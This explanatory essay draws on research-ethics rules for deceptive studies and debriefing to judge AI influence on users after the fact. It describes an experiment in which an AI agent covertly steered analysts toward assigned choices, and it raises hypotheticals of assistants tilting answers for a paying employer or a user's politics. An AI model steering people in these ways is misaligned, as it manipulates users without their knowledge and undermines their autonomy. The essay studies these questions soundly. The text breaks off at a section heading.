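# Deception and debriefing in human-subjects research as a model for judging AI influence after the fact

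## What is hindsight endorsement, and why compare it with deceptive research?

Hindsight endorsement is a person's approval of an influence on them after they learn that it happened and how it worked. An AI assistant that answers questions and gives advice will shift some of its users' beliefs, often without their noticing. Hindsight endorsement can serve as a test of which shifts are acceptable: an influence passes if the person would approve of it once they knew about it. Scientists who experiment on people have worked with a related rule for decades. They sometimes mislead participants, provided that an ethics committee has approved the plan and that they explain the deception afterwards.

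Suppose a woman asks an assistant to compare two job offers, and the answer opens with the risks of the first. She takes the second and later learns why the risks came first. She will probably be content if the reason was that she had mentioned a sick parent and the first job involved constant travel, but angry if it was that the second employer pays the assistant's developer for recruits. The answer could have the same wording in both cases and contain nothing false, so someone who read only the answer could not tell the cases apart. She needs to know how the influence worked to judge it, and the test lets her do so by her own standards, without anyone having to list every forbidden technique beforehand.

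Asking her first would be more respectful, and it is the normal rule in medicine and research, but it is hard to do in conversation. Every answer involves choices about what to put first, which example to use and how confident to sound, and each choice can influence a reader a little. An assistant that asked permission before each one would be unusable. Asking would also change the effect, since people read a paragraph differently if they expect it to favour one option.

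People also cannot object to an influence they have not noticed. On 27 October 2026, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic published an experiment with 50 specialists in causal data analysis, described in The Insider's Russian-language article *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. They had to make four choices, each between two defensible options, such as whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of cost. A secret coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for, and the experimenters forbade it to mislead anyone. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated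 the agent's arguments, sometimes word for word, and 15% mentioned where the arguments had come from.

The experimenters had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so these figures do not measure how far an ordinary assistant sways its users. The analysts who worked with the AI were also faster and made fewer serious mistakes. Those who didn't mention the agent's influence may still have noticed it. Still, it seems likely that many of these experts mistook the agent's reasoning for their own. If so, they could not approve or reject its influence until somebody told them about it.

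Deceptive research raises the same difficulty in a smaller, more orderly setting. Researchers cannot ask for full permission, because a participant who knew everything would no longer react naturally, so they have had to work out what they owe the people they deceive.

### A study with false scores

A psychologist wants to know whether a bad test result makes people give up sooner on the next task. People who do badly on a test may differ from people who do well in ability and much else, so she has a computer assign the scores at random. A hundred students take a reasoning test. Whatever they answered, half see a score in the top fifth and half see a score in the bottom fifth. Each student then gets a very hard puzzle, and the psychologist times how long they keep trying. One student, Dana, does well on the test but sees a score in the bottom fifth.

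The study is invented, but its method is ordinary. The University of North Carolina's April 2025 guidance, *Research Involving Deception or Withholding of Information*, includes a quiz with a false poor result among its examples. In *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (2024), the ethicist Sungwoo Um also mentions motivation studies that use false scores, and asks what an honest researcher owes to participants in such work.

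Before the psychologist can recruit anybody, a review board for research on people must approve her plan. Americans call this committee an institutional review board, or IRB, and many other countries call it a research ethics committee. It normally expects informed consent, which means that a person agrees to take part after learning the study's purpose, procedures and risks. The psychologist cannot tell students everything in advance, because a student who knows that the scores are random will not care about them. She therefore applies for an alteration of consent, which is the board's permission to leave out or change some of the information that informed consent normally requires. Under US rules the board can grant it only if, among other conditions, the study carries minimal risk, meaning no more than that of daily life or routine examinations. UNC has investigators submit the script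 of the later explanation with their application, so the explanation Dana will hear at the end is written before she signs up.

Dana answers a notice for a one-hour study of reasoning. The consent form's description of the test and the puzzle is accurate but incomplete. The form may also include a warning. UNC offers the sample sentence "Not all study details have been explained", and investigators who give no such notice must justify the omission. Dana can gather from that sentence that something is missing, but she has no reason to expect a lie. A franker form would state that the researchers may mislead her. By signing it, she would give prior agreement to deception, which means consenting in advance to take part in a study knowing that it may mislead you, but not how.

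During the hour, the psychologist times Dana's effort on the puzzle without telling her, and lies to her about the score. In research ethics, keeping quiet about the timing is incomplete disclosure, which means withholding information about a study's purpose or procedure without stating anything false. Lying about the score is deception, which means deliberately giving participants false information about a study or causing them to believe something false about it. The two can be hard to separate, because silence can also leave people with false beliefs. For example, UNC classifies a questionnaire about memories of growing up as incomplete disclosure. Participants don't know that the researchers have matched the statements to each person's demographic group to provoke an emotional response, so they could easily leave with a wrong idea of what the study was.

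When Dana puts the puzzle down, the psychologist debriefs her. Debriefing means telling participants after a study what was hidden or false, why, and what they can do about it. Universities provide templates for this. A researcher who follows UC Irvine's *Debriefing Statement* (2025) thanks the participants, tells them what they were led to believe and what was actually true, explains why the deception was necessary, and asks them not to discuss the study with anyone until it is over. So Dana hears that a computer picked her score at random, regardless of her answers, and that the experiment could not have worked if she had known.

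Um quotes Sommers and Miller's 2013 list of four purposes for debriefing. The first, which they call a "dehoax", is to remove false beliefs and tell participants the truth that researchers owe them. The second is to ease any distress, and the third is to hold the investigators accountable by having them justify the deception. The fourth is to let participants withdraw their data, which restores some of the autonomy that the deception took away. Dana probably needs the dehoax most, because she has spent half an hour believing that she reasons badly.

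UNC wants researchers to debrief participants right after they take part, but lets them wait until the whole study is finished if early participants might talk to later ones, as long as the consent form announces the delay and explains why. Researchers may skip debriefing if the truth would do more harm than the deception did, as it might if they had picked a student for his weight or because they judged him unattractive.

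Data withdrawal comes last. It means that a participant removes their data from the study, here after learning of the deception. A researcher using UC Irvine's template ends by asking participants whether she may still include their data now that they know the real reason for the study. If Dana refuses, the researcher leaves her puzzle time out of the analysis. UNC's board may require this option, especially when the data are sensitive, and under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should offer it whenever they have deceived someone. Withdrawing her data does not give Dana the choice she would have had at the start if she had known all the facts. Um argues that consent does not work retroactively, because after the debriefing she can understand, forgive or tolerate what happened, but can no longer decline it.

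### Matching the two cases

An AI's influence on a user has parts that correspond, at least roughly, to Dana's hour in the laboratory.

| Part | False-score study | AI influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The psychologist shows Dana a random score as if she had earned it | The order, emphasis or wording of an answer tilts a user towards one option without the user's noticing |
| Prediction of objection | The psychologist and the review board judge beforehand whether students would mind | The developer, or the model during the conversation, estimates whether the user would mind |
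| Disclosure | The psychologist debriefs Dana at the end of the session | Somebody would have to tell the user what the influence was and how it worked; ordinary use has no fixed moment for this |
| Reaction | Dana accepts the explanation, or resents the trick | The user approves, objects or does not care |
| Remedy | Dana drops the false belief and can withdraw her data | The user can reconsider the belief or decision, if it is not too late to change course |

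The comparison is an analogy, so it supports a conclusion about AI only if the research procedure protects participants and whatever protects them has a counterpart when people talk to an assistant. Both conditions are open to doubt, especially because a board approves one study at a time, with a known researcher and an end date, while the public uses an assistant continuously and on a vast scale.

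The two columns also differ in how much lying they involve. Dana's score was false, whereas the agent in Anthropic's experiment was told not to mislead, and the analysts followed it anyway. Much AI influence will look more like incomplete disclosure than deception. An assistant that has stored that its user is a convinced Democrat could slant an account of a Supreme Court ruling to suit her without saying anything false. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report, OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT forbid this, and such a user should get the arguments of both sides unless she has explicitly asked for a partisan view.

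### Predicted and actual endorsement

The objection test is whether people would object to what somebody did to them if they learned about it. In the predicted form, somebody else judges that the person would not object if told. In the actual form, the person knows what happened and has not objected. The board relies on a prediction when it approves the false scores, while Dana's reaction when the psychologist debriefs her shows whether she actually objects. Even if she doesn't, she may not be giving hindsight endorsement, because she could let the matter go without approving of it.

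A reasonable prediction that someone won't mind being misled can still be wrong. Um imagines a participant who cares a great deal about what the researcher misrepresented and says she would never have taken part had she known. Um rejects the defence that most people would not have minded, because the point of asking for consent was to find out what this participant wanted, reasonable or not. The person making the prediction also often has a stake in it, since a psychologist wants to run her study and a developer wants people to use its product. Debriefings can show that a researcher guessed wrong, and a review board that hears many participants were furious has a reason to refuse similar studies. If a developer never tells users how its product influenced them, nobody checks its prediction in this way.

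We also can't infer that people approve from the fact that they carry on as before. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as all-knowing authorities on personal questions such as whether to quit a job. They collected 140,000 prompts from 52 participants and built a tool that analysed each person's history. Participants were often unaware of how they had been using the models. They had seemed content with their use, but expressed dissatisfaction after seeing the analysis. However, they were judging their own habit rather than someone else's hidden act, and people who hand over their chat history may care more than most about what is in it.

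Some AI developers put a similar question in the rules they publish for their models' behaviour. Anthropic released such a document for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution*, as the text stood in June, treats it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude tries to influence someone in a way that it "expects the person to be upset about if they learned about it". This is the predicted form, and the AI system makes the prediction. OpenAI revised its own rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names human agency among the values behind them. A passage from the new text, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, bears directly on the difference between the two forms. OpenAI wants its models to consider how users might respond to relevant information or more time to think, but not to treat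 a predicted decision as one the user has already made. If a user is about to send an angry email that he may regret, the model can raise the point, and he decides whether to send it.

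## What must a review board find before it approves a deceptive study?

An American review board must record five findings before it approves a study that deceives participants, though none of the five mentions deception. They are listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), which mainly governs research that federal agencies conduct or support. The same five apply to every alteration of consent, whether a researcher wants to give participants false scores or leave one sentence off a consent form. Boards therefore have to work out for themselves how a deceptive study can meet each requirement.

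A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest cannot take part in a review, so a psychologist on the board cannot vote on her own study. Normally a majority of the members present must approve the plan. For some minimal-risk studies, the chair or an experienced member chosen by the chair can approve the plan alone, but only the full board can reject it.

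Every study, deceptive or not, must also meet general criteria. Researchers must keep risks as low as sound design allows and choose participants fairly. The board must judge that the risks are reasonable given any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The board can reject a pointless deception under these criteria, even though the five findings include no test of scientific value.

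### The five findings

*The study carries no more than minimal risk.* The board considers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Deception adds risks because a participant may suffer from believing the lie or feel foolish on learning the truth. The board compares the study's risks with those of daily life, but the standard leaves open whose daily life to use. A confident student who receives marks every week can shrug off one more bad score, but a student close to dropping out may not, and a board that pictures only the average student could overlook him.

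*The researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the alteration they have requested.* The board must assess each omission separately. The psychologist has a good reason to hide that the scores are random, but that does not entitle her to hide how long the session lasts or how frustrating the puzzle is. The regulations do not define "practicably", so the board must also decide how much extra cost or lost accuracy she should accept to avoid lying.

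*If the study uses identifiable private information or biological samples, the researchers need them in identifiable form.* This condition is rarely a problem for a laboratory study like the one with the false scores, because the psychologist can file each puzzle time under a number. But once nothing links a record to Dana, nobody can find it to delete it, so before destroying the link, the psychologist has to ask Dana whether she wants her data withdrawn.

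*The alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.* To make this finding, a board has to read "rights" narrowly, perhaps as the rights to leave without penalty, to privacy and to legal redress. If the word also covered a right to decide on full information, a false consent form would always adversely affect that right, and no deceptive study could be approved. The drafters can hardly have intended that, since the finding is part of a procedure for allowing alterations. But a board that uses the narrow reading assumes, without asking, that the deception itself wrongs no one.

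*Whenever appropriate, participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.* This is the only debriefing duty on the list, and it is weak. It sets no deadline and doesn't require researchers to admit that they lied, explain why, or offer to remove anyone's data. If a board considers an explanation inappropriate, it can approve a deceptive study with no debriefing. Some boards require more. Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* permits deception only if no practical honest method would achieve the same results and researchers give participants a clear debriefing that reveals the study's true purpose and the deception.

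A board that alters consent must still keep certain general requirements that are not on the list. One is that people receive the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. A reasonable student might well want to know that her score will be false. However low the risk, the board must therefore find either that this fact would not matter to a reasonable person's decision or that a general warning gives her enough information to decide.

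This requirement does not apply when a board waives consent altogether, although the Code of Federal Regulations demands the same five findings for a waiver. Read literally, the rules give a board more freedom to let a researcher skip consent than to let her use an incomplete consent form. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this.

### Professional codes and other countries

Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* quotes the American Psychological Association's (APA) rules on deception for its researchers. Under Standard 8.07, psychologists may deceive people only if the study's significant scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible,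 preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 requires psychologists, after any study, to offer prompt information about its nature, results and conclusions, correct misconceptions they know of, and try to minimise any harm they discover.

These standards are stricter about what happens afterwards and looser about harm than the federal list. A study that moderately upset many people could satisfy Standard 8.07 and still exceed minimal risk. Researchers who must follow both have to meet the stricter rule on each point.

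The standards quoted here come from the version of the code that took effect in January 2017, which the association is replacing. In August 2025, the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that the task force revising the code had received more than 2,650 comments on its draft and would release a new draft for public comment. *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme of sessions for APA's August 2026 convention, still describes the revision as under way, so the 2017 standards were probably still in force then.

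Britain's equivalent is the British Psychological Society's Code of Human Research Ethics, last revised in 2021. The University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) quotes the code's condition that the research objective must have "strong scientific merit". The society also considers a deception inappropriate if participants are likely to be angry or to object when they learn of it, so a board has to predict their reactions. The University of St Andrews repeats this rule to its researchers. Oxford's procedure treats incomplete disclosure as a type of deception, so a researcher there who withholds the purpose of a study has to justify it under the same procedure as one who lies about it.

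Canadian boards work from the Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2), the federal research agencies' joint policy. Under TCPS 2's *The Consent Process* (2022), a researcher must satisfy the board that she cannot properly address her question without altering the normal consent rules, and the board must consider whether another approach would let her follow them. *Free and Informed Consent*, a guide from the Justice Institute of British Columbia (JIBC), lists the detailed conditions. They resemble the American ones but also require the researcher to define the exact nature and extent of the alteration. This is useful because a board that knows exactly which statements are false can notice if the researcher later adds another.

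Australia's 2023 National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research sets extra conditions for active concealment and outright deception. The researcher must show that the deception will not expose participants to a greater risk of harm, and must later make available a full explanation of the real aims or methods and of why the deception was necessary. The board must also know of no likely reason why participants would have refused if they had fully understood the research.

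| Rules | Limit on harm | Explanation afterwards | Data withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal regulations | Minimal risk | Additional pertinent information, whenever appropriate | Not on the list |
| APA Standards 8.07 and 8.08 | No deception about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress | As early as feasible, and by the end of data collection | Psychologists must permit it |
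| Canada's TCPS 2 | Minimal risk | Whenever possible, practicable and appropriate | The debriefing plan may offer it |
| Australia's National Statement | No added risk of harm from the deception | A full explanation of the aims or methods and the reason for the deception | Researchers offer it where possible and appropriate |

The rules are most consistent in requiring a researcher to show beforehand that she needs the deception and that it is unlikely to do much harm. They differ more on what she owes participants later. Under the APA's standards, a participant normally gets an explanation and a way to remove her data, while the American regulations guarantee her neither. Verbeke, Krawczyk and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed research ethics guidelines in *Informed Consent and Debriefing When Deceiving Participants*, partly because they found existing scholarship on how to carry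 out informed consent and debriefing variable and insufficiently clear. Anyone who proposes to judge AI influence "as research ethics does" therefore needs to specify which rules they mean.

### Prior agreement to deception

American researchers do not need the five findings if they study adults with what the regulations call a benign behavioural intervention. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. Researchers must have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Examples include playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and deciding how to share a small sum of money. Researchers can collect data only from what participants say, write, type or are recorded doing. They must protect participants' privacy, for example by recording nothing that identifies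 them.

Participants must always agree in advance to the intervention and the data collection. If the researchers also want to deceive them about the nature or purposes of the study, it qualifies for the exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations only if participants agree in advance to be deceived.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2017) published an advisory committee's guidance on the exemption, with nine worked examples. In one that qualifies for the exemption, a restaurant's customers agree to fill in an anonymous survey after their meal, and the researchers tell them beforehand that certain aspects of the research will be revealed only at the end. The researchers secretly assign some diners to receive a suggested service charge and others to receive no suggestion. In an example that does not qualify, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the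 research team, posing as a prospective date, rejects each of them. These students have also agreed to take part and know that the researchers are withholding something. The committee decided against exempting this study because many students would feel shame or humiliation, and because the debriefing itself could have the same effect.

A third example shows how easily people overlook a deception. Business students browse either a social network or a news site, then try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution while the researchers time them. The committee concluded that the study would qualify if the students agreed to take part and the data were anonymous, but it did not discuss whether to warn the students about the puzzle. People normally assume that a puzzle has a solution, and the researchers rely on that assumption. By the definition used here, this is deception if the researchers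 intend the students to believe that the puzzle can be solved.

The diners in the restaurant example, like readers of UNC's sample sentence, are warned that information may be withheld but not that they may be given a false score. The regulation covers people who are "unaware of or misled" about the research, but a warning about missing information seems a poor basis for saying that someone has authorised a lie.

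The exemption moves most of the participants' protection to before the study. The committee reasoned that board review would add little when the risk is low and prior agreement respects people's autonomy. It advised researchers only to consider debriefing, as appropriate. People who consented to deception in advance may therefore be told less afterwards than people who did not, and some will never learn how they were deceived.

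The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller made the best-known case for prior agreement in *Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (2004). They argue that researchers can tell participants they will be deceived without revealing how. Participants in a typical deceptive study are misled about the experiment and also wrongly believe that the consent form is accurate, but the experiment usually needs only the first false belief. If the form warns people that it misdescribes part of the study, those who dislike being misled can decline, and the rest have some say over how researchers treat them. Wendler and Miller also want researchers to assure people on the form that an ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the important risks accurately.

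Such agreement is still limited, because Dana would know that the researchers may mislead her but not whether they will lie about her intelligence, her partner or the weather. She has to trust the board to limit the lie. Prior agreement therefore works best alongside an independent review, and it is least convincing when only the person who wants to deceive has looked at the plan.

Researchers also worry that a warning will make people suspicious and spoil the results. Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tested this in a 2010 pain experiment by asking only some volunteers to agree beforehand to being deceived. The warning did not change the size of the placebo effect. That is encouraging for pain research, but a placebo works differently from a false score. A student who feels she did well and remembers the warning may guess that a score in the bottom fifth is false. The psychologist could check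 by running a small pilot with and without the warning and asking each group whether they believed their scores.

Refusals can skew how acceptable a deception appears, even if the deception still works. The people who most dislike being misled are probably the most likely to refuse after a warning, so the remaining volunteers would take the debriefing more calmly than the general public would. A researcher who asked them afterwards whether they minded would record more approval, even though the deception was no more acceptable to those who refused.

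### The false-score study before the board

Suppose the psychologist submits her study. All hundred students are adults, and each receives $15 even if they leave early. She files scores and puzzle times under numbers and destroys the list of names after each session. The consent form describes the test and the puzzle accurately, mentions possible frustration, and warns that the researchers may mislead students about part of the study. She debriefs each student in person, about half an hour after the false score appears.

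She sensibly goes to the board instead of relying on the exemption. Her sessions are brief, and the advisory committee accepted ordinary anxiety about performance as benign, so the exemption might apply. But half of her students will see a humiliating score because she wants to know how they react to it, which makes the study uncomfortably close to the dating app.

On risk, the board notes that students often receive disappointing marks and that a poor result on a psychological test is a routine experience. The false belief lasts half an hour, and the researcher will be in the room when it ends. But the members are troubled that the consent form calls the test a measure of "academic potential". A student who believed that would take a bad score much harder, and the experiment works just as well if the form calls it a reasoning test, so the board tells her to change the wording.

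The board considers whether any honest alternative is practicable. She could ask students to imagine a bad score, but that would measure what people think they would do. She could compare students who really scored high and low, but they may differ in ability and persistence. Giving half the students a harder test and reporting their true marks is better, though some would blame the test and not feel they had failed. The board accepts that she needs the lie. It also accepts the hidden stopwatch, since students who knew she was timing their persistence might carry on just to look determined.

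The remaining requirements are easier to meet. She does not need names for her analysis. Students can stop at any time and keep the money, and nobody who teaches or marks them will see the score. She will explain the lie and offer to remove each student's data before she destroys the list. The board decides that the warning on the form tells a reasonable student enough to choose whether to take part, because the form hides no serious risk. It approves the study with the one change of wording. The study also seems to meet Standard 8.07, provided the board and the psychologist agree that the question is worth answering.

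In a variation of this case, the psychologist expects to need ten weeks to test everyone and worries that students who know the secret will tell their friends. She therefore wants to debrief all of them by email at the end, and she will keep the list of names until then. Everything else stays the same.

A student who takes part in the first week would now believe for almost ten weeks that she reasons worse than four fifths of her peers. In that time she might drop a demanding course or decide against applying for a doctorate. A real bad mark could have the same effect, but she would at least learn something about her work from it. This score was drawn at random, and the researcher would watch her act on it knowing that. The board refuses the plan because it cannot find that the alteration leaves her welfare unaffected, and it has good reason to doubt that the risk is still minimal.

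The board could hardly have refused on the debriefing clause alone, because the psychologist still intends to provide information afterwards. The delay might even satisfy the APA's standard, which allows her to wait until data collection ends if an earlier explanation isn't feasible. The weakness of the federal debriefing clause therefore matters more when a lie is insulting but harmless than when it could do damage. The board can insist on a prompt explanation to keep the risk from a damaging lie low, but the findings about risk and welfare give it little reason to insist when the lie is harmless.

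The psychologist can still save her study by testing all hundred students over one weekend and debriefing each of them on the spot, so that gossip has little time to spread. She will have to pay for more assistants and rooms, but the board can reasonably require that.

### Delaying or omitting the debriefing

Researchers usually delay debriefing because participants might talk to one another. A short delay does little harm when the deception is trivial, as when participants believe for a month that a survey about restaurant service had nothing to do with tips. How long a delay is acceptable depends on what participants might do in the meantime because of the false belief.

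Delaying the debriefing also delays making the data anonymous. To debrief people ten weeks later, a researcher has to keep their names or addresses, and to honour a late request to withdraw data, she has to keep the link between those names and the data. If she debriefs people before they leave, she can handle any withdrawal requests then and make the remaining data anonymous.

Researchers cannot always reach participants after a study. The advisory committee's guidance mentions a study in which researchers change the timing of a pedestrian crossing and film how people behave. The study does not qualify for the exemption unless the pedestrians agree in advance, and a board considering whether to waive consent would have to ask whether researchers could explain the study to them afterwards. Researchers might put up a sign or hand out leaflets, but many people would walk past. Taking pedestrians'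 names to write to them later would intrude on their privacy more than the filming did.

Debriefing is harder to require when the truth would hurt participants, and the APA has long allowed an exception for such cases. Athabasca University's *Principle H* reproduces a 1982 rule that let investigators delay or withhold information where "scientific or humane values" justified it, but gave them a special responsibility to ensure that participants suffered no damaging consequences. Standard 8.08 still lets psychologists withhold information about the nature of the research, but requires only that they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. It is unclear how this fits with Standard 8.07, which requires psychologists to explain any deception by the end of data collection and states no exception. A psychologist who stays silent and a participant who later finds out could each cite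 one of the standards. British institutions can be firmer. The University of Bath's *Covert and deceptive research and debriefing*, for example, requires debriefing in studies involving deception.

Sommers and Miller examined such omissions in their 2013 article, *Forgoing Debriefing in Deceptive Research*, which gives four purposes of debriefing. Take the student whom researchers recruited because of his weight while telling him that they had picked him at random. If they say nothing, they spare him distress but fail to serve the other three purposes: he keeps his false belief, they never have to justify themselves to him, and he cannot withdraw his data. Silence also suits the researchers, because telling him would be unpleasant for them too. A board should therefore ask for evidence that the truth would harm him, and not accept the researchers' reluctance to tell him as reason enough.

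In *Debriefing and Accountability in Deceptive Research* (2008), Franklin Miller, John Gluck and David Wendler put the most weight on accountability. They regard deception as a wrong that needs justifying even when the study is worthwhile and nobody suffers. Researchers answer for it in the debriefing, where they explain the deception and the reasons for it, apologise, and offer participants the chance to withdraw their data. On this view, a researcher cannot skip the debriefing merely because her lie was harmless, since she has to answer for the lie itself as well as for any harm it caused.

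An apology can make sense even from a researcher who followed an approved plan and would do the same again, because people do apologise for justified acts. A doctor who breaks an appointment to treat an emergency owes the waiting patient an apology, though she was right to go. Prior agreement is a stronger reason against an apology, because a participant who authorised the deception has less to complain about. The researcher still owes that participant the explanation, which the consent form usually promised.

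If researchers answer to participants through debriefing, satisfying the board is not enough. The board may be right that the weight study was worth doing and that silence was kinder, but the student never hears the reasons, so he has no chance to reject them.

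## How can a board tell beforehand whether participants would object?

The British Psychological Society's older ethical principles contain the professional rule on deceptive research that is closest to the proposed test for AI. Psychologists could not withhold information from participants or mislead them if the participants were "typically likely to object or show unease once debriefed". Psychologists had to apply this objection test before anyone had taken part, so they had to predict how participants would react. Anthropic's red flag for manipulation depends on the same kind of prediction.

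Even if participants seemed unlikely to object, the society required a psychologist to establish that no honest method was available and to have "extremely strong scientific or medical justification" for deliberately misleading anyone. Under the principles, debriefing does not justify the unethical parts of a study, so a psychologist who expected objections could not go ahead in the hope of persuading participants afterwards to accept the deception.

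The society later replaced these principles with its Code of Human Research Ethics. The University of Nottingham's *Ethics*, a chapter for psychology students, quotes the newer rule, under which a deception is inappropriate if participants' reaction to learning of it "is likely to lead to discomfort, anger or objections". The old wording included "typically", so a board could approve a deception that most participants would accept and a few would hate. The new wording omits that word and doesn't specify how many people have to be upset, so a strict board could reject a study because of those few. Discomfort is also easy to cause. A student who learns that she spent half an hour worrying about a random number will probably feel some, so boards that allow false scores at all presumably look for a stronger reaction.

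### Willingness to take part

The American rules grew out of a different question, whether the hidden fact would have changed a person's decision to take part. In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, Clarke (1999) quotes the American Psychological Association's 1992 code, which forbade psychologists to deceive participants about any "significant" aspect of a study that would change whether they wanted to take part, such as physical danger, discomfort or emotional upset. Clarke thought "significant" was so vague that psychologists could easily ignore the restriction.

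The association has since replaced this condition with its present limit on physical pain and severe emotional distress. The change weakens protection for people who would refuse for other reasons. Someone who would never knowingly help a study of how to sell cigarettes had good grounds for complaint under the 1992 wording if researchers disguised the study's purpose. Her grounds are weaker under the present rule on deception because the study would not hurt her.

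Some universities have kept the older standard. Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* (2023) rules out deception about significant aspects of a study that would affect people's willingness to participate, and the University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* has almost the same sentence. But both universities also let the board require researchers to ask again for consent to use the data if the deception "could have materially influenced" the decision to take part. Boards would seldom need this second rule if they always applied the first correctly. The most likely explanation is that a board makes its best guess before the study, and the second request for consent protects participants if the guess was wrong.

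The willingness standard and the objection test can give different results for the same person. A student who dislikes having her persistence measured might have declined to take part if she had known about the psychologist's hidden stopwatch, yet have no complaint afterward because the study was interesting. Dana, who saw the false low score, might have signed up for the $15 whatever the form said and still resent being lied to. Um gives a reason to take such resentment seriously. He thinks people have a right not to be deceived, separate from their right to make their own choices. Deceiving someone about her bank balance can violate the first right even if she has no plans for the money.

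### Asking other people

A board can rely on its own judgement. This takes no extra work, and experienced members may remember which earlier studies led to complaints. But board members may have little in common with the participants. For example, a fake letter from an immigration office could terrify a student on a visa, while a committee of citizens could think it harmless.

The British Psychological Society's principles warned that investigators may not know enough about people of other ages, genders and backgrounds, and that the best judge of whether a study will offend may be a member of the population it draws on. If there was any doubt, the psychologist had to consult others before starting, ideally people who shared the participants' social and cultural background. The advice of an ethics committee or of experienced colleagues with no stake in the study might also be enough.

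A few conversations can reveal an objection that nobody on the board had thought of, but they can't show how common it is. To estimate that, researchers can use presumptive consent. They describe the study fully and accurately, including the deception, to similar people who will not take part, ask whether they would have agreed to participate, and infer from their answers whether the actual participants would agree. Athabasca University's *Principle E* calls this procedure "assumed consent" and suggests that researchers should not proceed if too many people refuse, with "perhaps greater than 5%" as the limit.

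The psychologist should ask students whether they would agree to a session in which they will believe a false score for half an hour. If she instead asks whether they would take part knowing that the scores are random, they have little reason to refuse, since a score they know to be random can't hurt them.

Athabasca illustrates the method with an invented researcher, Sally, who wants to stage an abduction attempt to see how first-grade children respond to a stranger. She explains the plan to a separate class of 25. Most of the children like it, but one says it's not right to trick kids like that. Sally goes ahead, warns parents that a child could come to distrust adults, and arranges for a school counsellor to help if that happens. One child later does react this way, and the counsellor is ready. The objection was useful because the child gave a reason, which a tally of 24 to 1 would have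 left out. Sally's decision to continue is harder to accept, since the children she tricked had no say and she foresaw that they could lose trust in their parents and teacher.

### Testing the predictions

Psychologists began to study such forecasts in the 1970s, and Ellen Berscheid and colleagues published an early article in 1973. In *Legal and ethical aspects of nonreactive social psychological research*, Wilson and Donnerstein (1976) asked the public for its views on research whose participants don't know they are being studied. According to *Ethics and the Bogus Pipeline* (2001), an article on the ethics of a fake lie detector, Wilson and Donnerstein were among those who thought potential participants' insights should be a critical factor in judging a deception.

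In her doctoral dissertation, *Potential Subjects View Psychology Experiments*, Mannucci (1977) tried the method on ten experiments, describing them in plain language and emphasising what the participants had gone through. Eight were ethically controversial and one was harmless. She included the tenth, a Nazi experiment that subjected victims to prolonged freezing temperatures, to check that her method could detect an atrocity. Each reader received a booklet describing six of the ten. For each experiment, readers judged the possible benefits and harms to participants and whether it was ethical, and said whether they would take part and whether they would vote to permit it. Mannucci combined the answers into a score on a 21-point scale.

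Readers overwhelmingly rejected the Nazi experiment and sorted the other nine into three clear groups. They were usually enthusiastic about the top group, which included Solomon Asch's conformity study, and generally condemned the bottom group, which included a study of avoidance learning. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people believed they were giving someone painful electric shocks, fell in the middle because some readers applauded it and others condemned it. Milgram was Mannucci's adviser, so some caution is warranted about how she presented his work, though the result was hardly favorable to him.

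Two of the three experiments in the top group were stressful and had deceptive cover stories, a combination that some critics of psychology experiments had expected people to find disturbing. In general, readers objected to a deception only when it trapped participants in a situation that was distressing for other reasons, and they favoured studies from which participants could learn about themselves. A board that worries mainly about the deception may therefore be focusing on the wrong part of the study. However, Mannucci's readers knew about each deception before they judged it, so they could only estimate how they would feel about having been fooled. The divided response to Milgram's experiment also shows why average scores can mislead, since a study that half the readers detest can have the same average as one that everyone finds tolerable.

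More recent work also suggests that researchers can misjudge what people mind. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026) asked 157 people to evaluate 12 imaginary studies each, in which participants would talk to a chatbot. As expected, people were more willing to take part if the researchers made the data anonymous, and less willing if they kept it for longer or shared it more widely. But people were no less willing when a company managed the model than when a federal body did, and they were more willing when researchers would use the data for training or personalisation, despite the risk of leaks. The study is a preprint that has not passed peer review, and its participants judged only short descriptions. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg still want ethics boards to enforce safeguards,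 whatever participants think of them, which is sensible because people may accept a risk they haven't understood.

Neither study tracked people through a real experiment, so neither can show how well a forecast matches what participants feel at the debriefing. There is little evidence on this, although it would be fairly easy to collect. The psychologist could randomly split a group of students, describe the false-score study to one half and run it on the other, then ask everyone the same question about whether they object. If the readers objected less often than the participants, boards would know that a written description leaves out something important.

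### How many objections are too many?

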